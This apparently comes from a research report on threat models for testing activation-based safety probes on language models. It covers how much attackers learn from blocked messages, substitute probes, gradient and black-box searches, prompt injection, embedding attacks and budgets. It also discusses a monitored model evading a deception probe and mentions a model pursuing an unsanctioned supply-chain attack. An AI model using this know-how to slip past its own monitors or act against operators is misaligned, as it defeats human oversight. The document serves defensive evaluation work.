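| The model's replies | Whether the model helped; if it didn't, often not whether the model refused or a monitor stepped in |
| The probe's yes-or-no decision | Which side of the threshold a message falls on, but not how far from it |
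| The probe's score | Whether a rewording came closer to the threshold, even if both versions raised the alarm |
| The probe's weights only | The direction $w$, but no activations to compare with it |
| The model's weights only | The activations for any input, and a substitute probe trained on them |
| Both sets of weights | The exact score of any input and its gradient, offline and without the operator noticing |

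The two sets of weights are worth much more together than apart. A gradient search needs to know how the probe's logit changes when an input vector $v$ changes, which is

$$\frac{\partial (w \cdot h)}{\partial v} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial v}\right)^{\!\top} w$$

The factor in brackets describes how the activation $h$ responds to the input and comes from the model's weights, while $w$ comes from the probe's weights. An attacker who lacks either set of weights has to guess or estimate the missing factor.

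Published definitions of black-box access differ. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) counts an attacker who sees the model's output probabilities as black-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classifies that access as grey-box, along with access to a safety classifier's responses. Its black-box level can include permission to switch the safety classifiers off. A tester who sends the same message with the classifiers on and off can usually tell whether the classifiers or the model stopped it, which an ordinary user can't do.

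*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker uses the classifier's decisions, its scores, or a different model. The paper also shows how a study can assume too much access. US voting standards forbid manufacturers to make their specifications proprietary, so several earlier studies assumed that attackers would have the ballot classifier's weights. The attackers in the 2026 study succeeded without access to the weights or the architecture.

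Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even without access to its weights. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search against a defence for AI agents and succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its published description and code. Anthropic and Google have announced that they use probes, and OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it had added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse of GPT-5.6. A test that assumes the attacker doesn't know about the probe would therefore be hard to justify for these services.

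### What a blocked message gives away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and less if the attacker can predict it. If a service blocks 99% of an attacker's attempts, each answer carries only about 0.08 bits on average. A score rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. Scores also show the attacker which failures were close. Two rewordings that score 0.97 and 0.71 are both blocked at a threshold of 0.5, but an attacker who sees the scores knows to improve the second.

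Nasr and colleagues make the same point about automated searches. If the only feedback is whether the attack succeeded, the search can't measure progress and becomes essentially random. Services that report scores can reveal less by rounding them. The classification model tested in *FlipJev* (2026) rounds its probabilities to 0.01, which hides improvements much smaller than that.

Blandfort and Graham found that GPT-5's success rate at finding high-stakes conversations that a probe missed rose from 8% to about 64% when it received feedback on its earlier attempts. Hiding a probe's score doesn't necessarily stop a patient attacker. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an automated method defeated deployed classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI by seeing only whether each input was blocked. The method took months to develop and was run on accounts exempt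 from bans.

In a cascade, an attacker who gets an answer can't tell whether the probe missed the message or the second model overruled the probe. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial on live traffic, the full system would have let through more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalated. The share would be lower for attackers' messages, but an attacker still couldn't tell which had happened.

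An alarm can also be invisible to the attacker. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system for its own workloads in which activation classifiers check every token a model produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. An attacker who sees no immediate reaction learns little from any single attempt, but a harmful action may be complete before anyone responds. Blocking immediately prevents more harm, but it also gives the attacker more information.

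*GreyZone* (2026), a study of automated testing services for AI agents, notes that these services may also get feedback on only part of what the agent did. Suppose a tester plants a malicious instruction in a document and sees only the agent's final reply. If nothing bad happens, the agent may have resisted the instruction or never opened the document.

### Substitute models and probes

An attacker without the probe's weights can train a substitute. If a service runs a public open-weight model with a secret probe, anyone can compute the model's activations on their own labelled examples and fit a linear probe with weights $w'$. How well an attack on the substitute works on the real probe depends on the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $w'$. Moving an activation by a distance $r$ directly against $w'$ lowers the real logit by

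$$r\,\lVert w \rVert \cos\theta$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the real probe had $w = (2, -1)$ and the harmful message lay 0.67 from the boundary. A substitute probe with $w' = (1, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.89 with $w$, so moving the message against $w'$ crosses the real boundary after a distance of 0.75. If the cosine were 0.3, the distance would be 2.24, and if it were zero, the message would never cross. Keeping the probe secret therefore protects it only to the extent that independently trained probes differ. A defender can measure this by training several probes on different data and checking how often an attack on one also defeats the others.

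If the model's weights are also secret, the attacker needs a substitute model. Soft prompts don't carry over directly, but the attacker can try any text that worked on the substitute. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial images made against classifiers trained to resist attacks (robust classifiers) transfer better to other models, especially other robust ones. The proposed explanation is that this training makes models rely on meaningful features they share. If probes behave the same way, a published robust probe could help people attack secret ones, but the study covers only images.

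### Gradient tests and black-box tests

The defender has both sets of weights, so a gradient test takes little compute. A single gradient shows how each of the 81,920 numbers in a 20-vector soft prompt affects the score. A tester who saw only scores and changed one number at a time would need 81,920 extra queries to learn this.

Other researchers can also exactly repeat a gradient test if they have the weights, the messages and the settings. Commercial services are harder to study because companies often update them without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues point out. A black-box result may therefore describe a system that has since changed.

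Gradient tests are often stronger as well, but they can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine image defences accepted at a leading conference and circumvented seven of them. Some defences only make gradients useless, which stops a standard gradient search without removing the adversarial inputs.

A linear probe can produce this effect by accident. The gradient of its score $s$ equals the gradient of its logit multiplied by $s(1-s)$. This factor is 0.15 at a logit of 1.5 but about 0.00005 at a logit of 10, where a search that follows the score's gradient would barely move. The yes-or-no decision is even less useful to such a search because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tester can avoid the problem by following the logit's gradient instead.

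A black-box search is a useful check on a gradient attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) notes that attacks without gradients are often enough to break a defence against adversarial images. If such an attack succeeds where a gradient attack with the same permitted inputs fails, the gradient attack was too weak.

Black-box tests also match more deployments. They can cover the whole service, including its tokenizer, filters and cascade, whereas a gradient test often covers only the probe. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger systems. A filter in front of the probe may stop an attack that would defeat the probe alone.

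A black-box test may fail to find an attack only because the search was poor. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model whose unsafe behaviour depends on a secret trigger controlled by its deployment environment. The construction uses cryptographic functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so a tester who only sends queries can't feasibly find the trigger. Inspecting the model's internals avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the probe's accuracy. Someone would have to build such a model on purpose, so the argument shows a limit on what black-box testing can guarantee but doesn't show how often it misses unsafe behaviour in practice.

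### Why text is harder to search with gradients

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and an attacker can make changes that small to a soft prompt. In text, the smallest change replaces one whole token with another, and the gradient's estimate of the effect may be badly wrong for a change that large.

Suppose a tester considers replacing "lock" with "key", and let $u$ be the position along the straight line between their embeddings, with "lock" at 0 and "key" at 1. If the probe's logit along this line is

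$$f(u) = 1 - 2u + 4u^2$$

then it is 1 at "lock" and its slope there is −2. The gradient therefore predicts a logit of −1 at "key", low enough to avoid the alarm, but the true value is 3. A soft prompt could stop at $u = 0.25$, where the logit reaches its minimum of 0.75. A text search has no token there.

Changing several tokens at once makes the predictions even less reliable, since the effect of one replacement can depend on the others. A text search therefore has to run the model on many candidates to find ones that work. Nasr and colleagues cite a standard gradient method that takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to choose a 20-token suffix. They consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and used one against only one of the 12 defences they studied, but that attack succeeded 96% of the time.

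*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that testing more candidates at each step of a gradient-guided attack helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already identified the most important changes.

### When people do better than programs

Programs have long been better than people at attacking image classifiers, since nobody can work out by hand how to adjust thousands of pixels. But people attacking language models know how to make a request sound reasonable, and can think of an entirely new approach when the last one fails. Rando and colleagues note that many successful attacks on language models depend on qualities like these, which are hard to turn into a formula for a program to optimise.

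Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search in a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants tried to make defended AI agents carry out malicious instructions, and could watch an agent's reasoning and actions. The search attempted 29 of the scenarios and succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29.

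The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario and only one had to succeed, while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The results are therefore better evidence for testing with many people than for the claim that a typical person beats a program.

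Tests with people are also hard to repeat. In the competition, 23.8% of submissions against one model succeeded when a text filter protected it, compared with 9.3% when nothing did. The participants probably differed in skill or effort between the two cases, since the filter is unlikely to have helped them.

In 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model trained to find vulnerabilities in other models. It reported that GPT-Red's prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads) were highly effective against OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more resistant but still plans to use human and outside testers.

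### Tests that adapt to the defence

A defence can look strong because testers used attacks that its designers already knew about. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of them, the original tests had found attack success rates near zero, but those tests usually used fixed lists of known attacks or generic searches with little computing power. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used more computing power, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

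Nasr and colleagues explain that designers often use known attacks to build a defence, so testing it on similar attacks mainly shows that it recognises familiar examples. Real attackers can read about the defence and send something new. The researchers conclude that no evaluation can prove that a defence is robust, and that testers should try as hard as possible to break it and report if they fail.

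None of the 12 defences was a safety probe. The closest were four filters that classify text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, the automated search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Without any defence, it succeeded every time. The fourth filter also raised the median number of queries per successful attack from 13 to 46. However, it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, which few operators would accept.

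Fixed lists of old attacks are still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. The old attacks take little work to rerun, but only the new ones test how the system holds up against an attacker who adapts.

### Giving testers more access than attackers

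Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. The first assumption follows Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs leak and staff change jobs, so a defence that depends on secrecy may fail suddenly.

Another reason to give testers the weights or scores is that they have less time than attackers. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model stays in service. The extra access partly makes up for this difference, because testers can use it to find in days what a black-box attacker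 might need months to find.

Charnock and colleagues write mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities, but their reasoning also applies to probes. They argue that testers with deeper access miss fewer dangers, and that access to a safety classifier allows more targeted tests of its weaknesses. They also acknowledge that a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers, and that even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. They suggest letting testers run white-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. A company could test a probe this way by returning scores and gradients without releasing the weights of the probe or the model.

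The objection to giving the attacker too much access in a test is that the test can reject a defence that would have helped. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from case studies that real attackers use simple tactics, and they call for threat models to consider what an attack costs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes this argument further for network intrusion detection systems. Attackers can't see such a system's gradients or query it freely, and the paper calls most defences against gradient attacks expensive for little return.

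The argument is weaker for chatbots, which answer anyone who sends a message. Operators also rarely find out how an attacker produced a message, so a lack of evidence for sophisticated attacks may partly reflect a lack of visibility. But the objection is right that white-box results alone can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose two probes perform as follows:

| | Misses when the attacker has both sets of weights | Misses when people send messages |
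|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 95% | 10% |
| Probe B | 80% | 40% |

A company that looked only at the white-box test would choose probe B, even if nearly all its attackers were people sending messages. Probe A is better for that company, provided it keeps the weights secret and has other protection in case they leak. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters that fail their tests can still stop unsophisticated attackers. Testers can report the miss rate both at the access they expect attackers to have and at the highest access the testers can arrange.

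### Budgets

An attacker who can try a million times is more dangerous than one who can try ten times, even if both see the same feedback. Testers measure the difference in several ways:

| Budget | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Messages sent to the monitored service | Work done offline on a substitute |
| Computation | Arithmetic by all the models used in the search | Human effort and earlier preparation |
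| Time | Hours from start to success, or hours of expert work | How many people or machines worked at once |
| Money | Fees for queries, hardware and helper models | The cost of developing the method |
| Accounts | Accounts the attacker can open and lose | How much each account can send before it closes |

Queries can be very cheap. *FlipJev*, a study of attacks on email classification, made 47,183 queries for $2.48. At the 65,000 queries an hour that the researchers measured on a similar task, this would take about 44 minutes. If each query cost one cent, as it might on a larger model, the same search would cost about $472. A limit in dollars therefore doesn't tell us how many queries an attacker can make unless we also know the price per query.

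The cost of accounts may limit an attacker more than the cost of queries. Suppose a search needs 100,000 messages, the service blocks half of them, and it closes an account after 100 blocks. The attacker then needs 500 accounts. These would cost $2,500 at $5 each, while the queries would cost about $5 at *FlipJev*'s price. A test that uses an account the service never closes leaves out the cost of replacing accounts.

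The service may also treat an account differently before closing it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. An attacker whose account is flagged then learns about a stricter system than other users face. To reproduce this, a tester has to use accounts that start unflagged and can become flagged.

Expert time is a natural measure for attacks by people. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies describes an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. Effort also varied by subject, from about 10 minutes for some harmful content to five hours for biological misuse. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system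 it tested, so a test that recorded only whether experts eventually succeeded would have shown no improvement.

Some newer test designs make the query budget explicit. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) treats black-box testing as a metered channel and reports the total number of dialogues along with the findings. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gives every attacker the same library of 30 attacks, so the comparison depends on the order in which they try them. One version reorders the attacks after each harmful request, based on which have worked so far. Feedback on one request can therefore reduce the number of queries needed for the next, and a tester who starts afresh each time would miss this advantage.

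A success rate reported only for the full query budget doesn't show how the attack progressed. Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search 800 queries per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. They suspect that several independent runs would make better use of the remaining queries than one long run. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries would let readers see where the search levelled off and find the rate for an attacker limited to 50 queries.

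## Which attackers are realistic in which deployment

The deployment determines much of what an attacker can see, send and spend. Someone typing into a chatbot and someone with a stolen copy of its weights may want the same instructions, but only the second can compute gradients. Five kinds of attacker cover most of the situations a probe might face:

| Attacker | Goal | Permitted inputs | Access | Likely budget |
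|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a closed service | Help with something harmful | Text, often images | Replies and refusals | Weeks of effort, some money, a few accounts |
| Outsider who plants text | Turn the model against its user | Part of a document or web page | Often no feedback | Many copies of the text, perhaps one chance with each reader |
| Person running an open-weight model | Any use of the model | Anything, including embeddings and activations | The model's weights | Their own hardware and time |
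| Insider or thief | Unrestricted use, or preparing attacks on the live service | Anything on the copy, text on the live service | The model's weights, perhaps the probe's | From one employee's evenings to a state's resources |
| The monitored model | Deceive without raising an alarm | Only the text it writes itself | Usually no view of the probe | The occasions on which it runs |

### Users of closed services

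The probes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described for their chatbots are mainly meant to detect the first attacker. Kramár and colleagues describe this attacker as a malicious user who wants help with something like a cyberattack. They also quote Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards, which concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make weapons.

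*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In this one, the testers must have at least the same resources as the novices, be more competent on average, and be free to send any input the service accepts.

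A novice can buy an attack that someone more skilled discovered. In the example, the developer buys working jailbreaks on black markets whenever their price falls below what a novice might pay. A test in which unskilled people write their own prompts would miss these attacks. Anthropic had a similar concern in May 2025, when it aimed its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 at universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests and so are worth passing on.

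Clymer and colleagues measure a safeguard by the time it costs the attacker. A simplified version of their calculation, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Suppose 100 people a year consider a harmful project:

| Situation | Weeks needed | People who persist that long |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 20 | 10 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 12 | 40 |
| Assistant with safeguards that take 3 weeks to evade | 15 | 25 |

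The assistant adds 30 attempts a year without safeguards and 15 with them. If evading the safeguards took more than eight weeks, a novice would be faster without the assistant. A probe could therefore greatly reduce the risk even if every sufficiently patient attacker eventually got past it.

The method also counts the time attackers would lose when their accounts are closed. Closing testers' accounts would keep interrupting their search, so the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have lost one, and adds time to their total. To determine how much time to add, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the service's identity checks.

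### Text planted where the model will read it

The second attacker puts instructions in a web page or document and waits for someone's AI agent to read it, without ever contacting the service directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the classification of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this resource control. The attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The report compares it to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

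The user is the victim here, so closing the account would punish the wrong person. The probe also has to detect a different pattern, an innocent request followed by a hostile instruction inside a file, and it may have seen few examples of this if it was trained on harmful requests from users.

This attacker controls only part of the context and has to choose the text before knowing the rest. If $c$ is the surrounding conversation and $t$ the planted text, the best the attacker can do against the probe is

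$$\max_{t \in S} \Pr_c\left[\, s(c,t) \le \tau \,\right]$$

leaving aside whether the model obeys. A test that searches for a new text for each conversation gives the attacker too much. Suppose there are four conversations and two possible texts, one of which gets past the probe in the first two conversations and the other in the last two. A separate search for each conversation would succeed every time, but an attacker who has to commit to one text succeeds in only half of them.

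The attacker may have better feedback than it seems, because if the agent is a commercial product, they can open an account and test attacks on their own documents. They still won't know the victim's system prompt or what else the victim has asked the agent to do.

### Attackers who hold the weights

Someone who runs an open-weight model themselves can feed it any embeddings, which is why Schwinn and colleagues consider embedding attacks a realistic threat to such models. These attacks are rarely a realistic threat to a probe on the same model, because the person running it can switch the probe off instead of searching for embeddings that lower its score.

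Someone who steals the weights is in the same position. RAND, a US research organisation, warns that stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". An insider with enough authority might also be able to turn off the probe on the live service. Defending against these people requires access controls and logs, and a more robust probe adds little.

The probe matters when someone uses a copy of the model to prepare an attack on a deployment they don't control. For example, if a chat service runs a public open-weight model, an attacker can develop adversarial text on their own copy, using a substitute probe. The attack is easier to prepare if an insider leaks the real probe's weights. A realistic test for these attackers would allow white-box access to the model, and perhaps to the probe, but restrict the attack to inputs that a user can type.

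### Controlling embeddings but not the probe

A soft-prompt attack on a probe is a realistic threat only if the attacker controls the embeddings and someone else controls the probe. A few deployments meet both conditions.

Some software for serving language models accepts embeddings from clients. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, documentation for a widely used open-source server, explains how to send them through an OpenAI-compatible API once the operator has enabled the feature. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents sending embeddings as a way to keep sensitive text off the server, and AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* suggests it for vectors from an image encoder or a retrieval system.

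NVIDIA's software accepts up to 10 megabytes per request. A vector of 4,096 four-byte numbers takes 16,384 bytes, so a client can send about 600 of them. A robustness test for such a service should therefore allow hundreds of free vectors, far more than the 20 or so common in research on prompt tuning. What a client can change also depends on the interface. One of vLLM's two interfaces adds the usual control tokens around the client's vectors, but the other leaves this to the client, who then also decides what replaces the system prompt.

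vLLM warns operators to enable the feature only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the server. A separate vLLM security guide limits the size of embeddings from clients so that a small request can't fill the server's memory. These precautions protect the server from crashing, and a soft prompt of the right shape and size would pass them. How many operators offer the feature to strangers is unclear, and the warning suggests that few should.

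Research on privacy could make such services more common. In split inference, the client's computer keeps the text and sends only vectors to the company that runs the model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) objects that this doesn't fit existing infrastructure, because clients have to run part of the model and take part in training. It also notes that embeddings take more bandwidth to send than text.

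These proposals mostly defend against a different attacker. *OSNIP* (2026), for example, treats the server as an adversary that follows the rules but records everything it receives to reconstruct the user's message. An operator with a misuse probe worries about the client instead. The two aims conflict. If clients send ordinary embeddings, the server can rule out soft prompts by requiring every vector to match a row of the embedding table, but matching the vectors to rows also lets it read the message.

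Disguising the embeddings to protect the user also prevents the check. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) has the client compress the embeddings and add random noise, and trains the model to work with the result. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) have the client multiply each embedding by a secret rotation matrix $R$, and modify the model so the server can calculate entirely on rotated vectors.

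Rotation would also affect a probe on the server. A probe trained on ordinary activations has weights $w$, but the server now sees $Rh$ in place of $h$, and $w \cdot Rh$ is generally not the right logit. The probe would work with rotated weights, since

$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$$

but only the client knows $R$. If the operator asks the client for $Rw$, a dishonest client could send some other vector, and the probe would be removable after all.

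Soft prompt attacks are also realistic when an operator deploys a downloaded model that someone else has altered. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who changes the embedding of one or more tokens in an open-weight model and republishes it. Anyone who later types those tokens unknowingly feeds the model vectors that the attacker chose. The operator may add a probe after downloading the model, and the attacker can't remove it.

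Many people use republished files. Yang and colleagues report that the official version of one Llama 2 model had about 1.4 million downloads in March 2024, and that a compressed version uploaded by a single user had about 248,000. These figures show how far an altered file could spread, but not that anyone has altered one.

This attacker has much less freedom than the client of an embedding service. The publisher must fix the vectors in advance, without knowing which probe the operator will add, and the same vectors have to work with every message. A soft-prompt test that finds new vectors for each message, using the probe's own gradient, would greatly exaggerate this threat. The operator can also compare the embedding table with the original developer's. Compression changes all the numbers slightly, but a large change to a single row should still stand out.

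Vassilev and colleagues classify public fine-tuning services as model control, because customers can change the behavior of a model that the company still runs. A probe trained on the original model may be less accurate on the fine-tuned model's activations, even if the customer means no harm. Testing for this requires changing the model's weights, which a soft prompt does not do.

### The monitored model as the attacker

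A deception probe is meant to detect deception by the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute has examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other people rely on. Models can therefore act against their operators' wishes, but this doesn't establish that they would try to evade a probe or be able to.

Users, operators and tools supply most of a model's context, and the tokens the model generates are fed back as ordinary rows of the embedding table. The model therefore doesn't set its input embeddings directly, and its activations follow from the context and its weights.

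A soft prompt therefore stands in for internal states that the model might reach in some other way, such as through an unusual conversation, a long chain of reasoning or further training. The tester wants to know whether there are states in which the model still deceives but the probe doesn't flag it. Free vectors are a convenient way to look for such states, but they can make the probe seem either less or more reliable than it is.

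As critics of soft-prompt tests object, soft prompts can put the model in states it would never otherwise reach, but they can also miss states that it does reach. Soft prompts cover everything that text can produce only if they are free to replace the whole context. Twenty vectors in front of a fixed conversation may be unable to reproduce the effect of 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Further training also changes the weights, and therefore the activations that any input can produce, so a probe that withstands every soft prompt on the current model could still fail on a later version.

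A worst-case search also assumes that something is optimising against the probe. If a model deceives for reasons unrelated to the probe, its internal states will vary from one lie to the next, but nothing pushes them towards the probe's weak spots. The average miss rate over many varied examples of deception would then be more informative than the lowest probe score found with soft prompts. The worst case becomes more relevant if developers penalise a model in training whenever the probe fires, since training could then reward the model for hiding deception from the probe as well as for being honest.

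The model's budget is hard to define for the same reason. A company may run a model millions of times a day, but if the probe's alarms never reach the model, it can't use one conversation to do better in the next. Training, or notes the model keeps between sessions, could carry information about the alarms into later conversations. A threat model for a deception probe should therefore state whether the probe's output can reach the model or influence its training, much as one for a chat service states what a user learns from a blocked message.

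It is not known whether soft-prompt results predict failures on text or anything about real deception. Researchers could investigate the link to deception by testing the same probes on models that learned to deceive in other ways, but they would still have to distinguish real deception from role-play or a changed belief.

### Who the official documents have in mind

Official documents and developers define attackers in ways that are hard to compare. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by their goals, what they know and what they can control. For generative AI, they list control of the training data, the ability to send queries, control of resources that the model reads, and control of the model. They don't separately list the ability to choose embeddings while someone else runs the model. It could count as an unusually powerful kind of query, but a tester who reads "query access" will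 probably think of text.

Their categories also don't include the attacker's budget. NIST does address this in a separate draft from January 2025, which says that misuse risk depends partly on malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leaves the choice of attacker to the developer. It recommends turning a usage policy into a requirement for the safeguards, so "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" would become "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". It also considers it valuable to name the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them. It does not cover protection against model theft. Anthropic also treated jailbreaks and model theft separately in 2025, with safeguards on the live service against jailbreaks and separate security to protect the weights from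 non-state attackers.

That separation makes sense for probes, which can't protect a copy of the model that someone else runs. But if one team tests the probe against users and another guards the weights, both may fail to test the probe against text that an attacker prepares with leaked weights and then sends to the live service.

Clymer and colleagues handle exclusions more explicitly. Their safety case contains a separate claim that the assistant poses no risk except by helping novices in one particular way. A developer who uses their argument has to defend that claim, and can't just leave skilled attackers out of the test. Similarly, a developer testing a probe would explain why the test excludes attackers who can supply embeddings. For example, the service might accept only text and images, and the operator might have checked its model files.

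OpenAI's August 2026 account of monitoring its own workloads describes activation classifiers that check what the company's models produce. The same kind of probe may therefore face an outside attacker in one deployment and the developer's own model in another, and a robustness figure from one is weak evidence about the other.

### Observed, affordable or possible

People who call an attack realistic may mean that someone has done it, that someone has the resources to do it, or that nothing rules it out.

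Observed attacks tend to be simple. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. According to US prosecutors, one man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had built to fool it, using methods such as cropping and blurring rather than optimisation.

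This is good evidence that many attackers don't need gradients, but weaker evidence that none use them. The 100 examples came from pages the detector had scored as borderline, so a page that fooled it completely wouldn't have been in the sample. New systems also have no history of attacks, so a standard based only on observed attacks wouldn't require developers to test against any attack until the first incident.

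Testing every possible attack has the opposite problem, because some attacks may take far more resources than they are worth or require access that no attacker in a given deployment has. For example, a service that takes only text gives attackers no way to submit a soft prompt through its interface, even though the model would accept one. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box attacks as a way to test a system against its worst-case adversary, and call black-box attacks the most practical.

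For a company deciding whether to launch, the most useful standard seems to be what an attacker can afford, which is the standard Clymer and colleagues use. It is also the standard that changes fastest. The median random search that Boreiko and colleagues ran against a small open model would take about nine minutes on one processor. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, that search costs 30 cents, and a novice with $30,000 could pay for 100,000 of them. The novice can buy enough computation but also needs to know which search to run, how to set it up and what to do when it fails. A capable AI assistant can supply much of that knowledge.

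Some evidence suggests that models can do this work. In Blandfort and Graham's experiment, GPT-5 found many conversations that a probe misjudged. Kramár and colleagues report early positive results from automating the search for adaptive attacks with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve programs. But they were testing their own defence and knew far more about it than a stranger would. A commercial assistant may also refuse to help, or flag the user who asks, but someone with an open-weight model faces neither obstacle.

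In the invented example of the harmful project, suppose an AI assistant cuts the time needed to evade the safeguards from three weeks to three days. The whole project then takes about 12 and a half weeks, and nearly all of the 40 people who would have persisted without safeguards now persist despite them, so the probe loses most of its benefit even though it hasn't changed. Testers who work without AI assistants would miss this, and would break the rule that testers should have at least the attacker's resources.

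An estimate of attackers' resources therefore needs a date. Clymer and colleagues ask the developer to show that risk will stay below the limit for the next month, and to keep testing after launch with whatever new methods users might find. They say the month is arbitrary and is meant to represent the time a developer needs to notice and fix a problem.

Better assistants make searching cheaper, but they don't change what a service accepts.

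## What a defence can claim from the attacks it faced

After a robustness test, the defender knows which attacks the testers tried and how many got past the probe. Anyone who relies on the probe also cares about untried attacks. How far the result applies to them depends on how the tested inputs relate to the untested ones, and on whether the defender has a proof of robustness or has only searched for a successful attack without finding one.

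### From one set of inputs to another

The sets of permitted inputs are nested, from natural text up to free activations, so some results carry over automatically:

| Result on one set | For a larger set that contains it | For a smaller set inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone found an attack | The probe fails there too | Nothing follows, unless the attack lies in the smaller set |
| Someone proved that no attack exists | Nothing follows | The probe is robust there too |
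| A search found no attack | Nothing follows | Weak evidence at best |

A text suffix that defeats a probe also disproves a claim of robustness to soft prompts of the same length, because the suffix is itself a sequence of embeddings. The reverse doesn't hold, since a soft prompt that defeats the probe doesn't disprove a claim about text. Likewise, if an attacker without the weights defeats a probe in 50 queries, the probe isn't robust to an attacker with the weights and 500 queries, who can use the same input.

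A single successful attack refutes a claim about every input, such as "no rewording gets past this probe", but not a claim about a rate, such as "the probe misses fewer than 5% of rewordings".

A failed soft-prompt search doesn't show that a probe is safe from text, because the search may have missed an attack. Ruling out every attack is hard to prove for a whole language model, but the proof is simple for a linear probe if the activation can only move a limited distance. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the harmful message lies about 0.67 from the boundary, so moving its activation by up to 0.6 can't stop the alarm. This holds for every message whose activation lies within 0.6 of the original, even if nobody has written it yet. A rewording that moves the activation by 0.8 could still avoid the alarm, and a defender can't tell from the wording how far a new message will move it.

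### Three hundred failed attempts

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the earlier formula for a run of failures lets testers say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1% per attempt.

That sounds reassuring until an attacker also makes 300 attempts. At 1% each, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The two 95% figures match because they come from the same calculation. The bound is the success rate at which 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A tester who makes only as many attempts as the attacker can therefore promise very little about whether the attacker will succeed.

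To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with $N$ attempts has at most a probability $q$ of succeeding, testers need about

$$n = N \times \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

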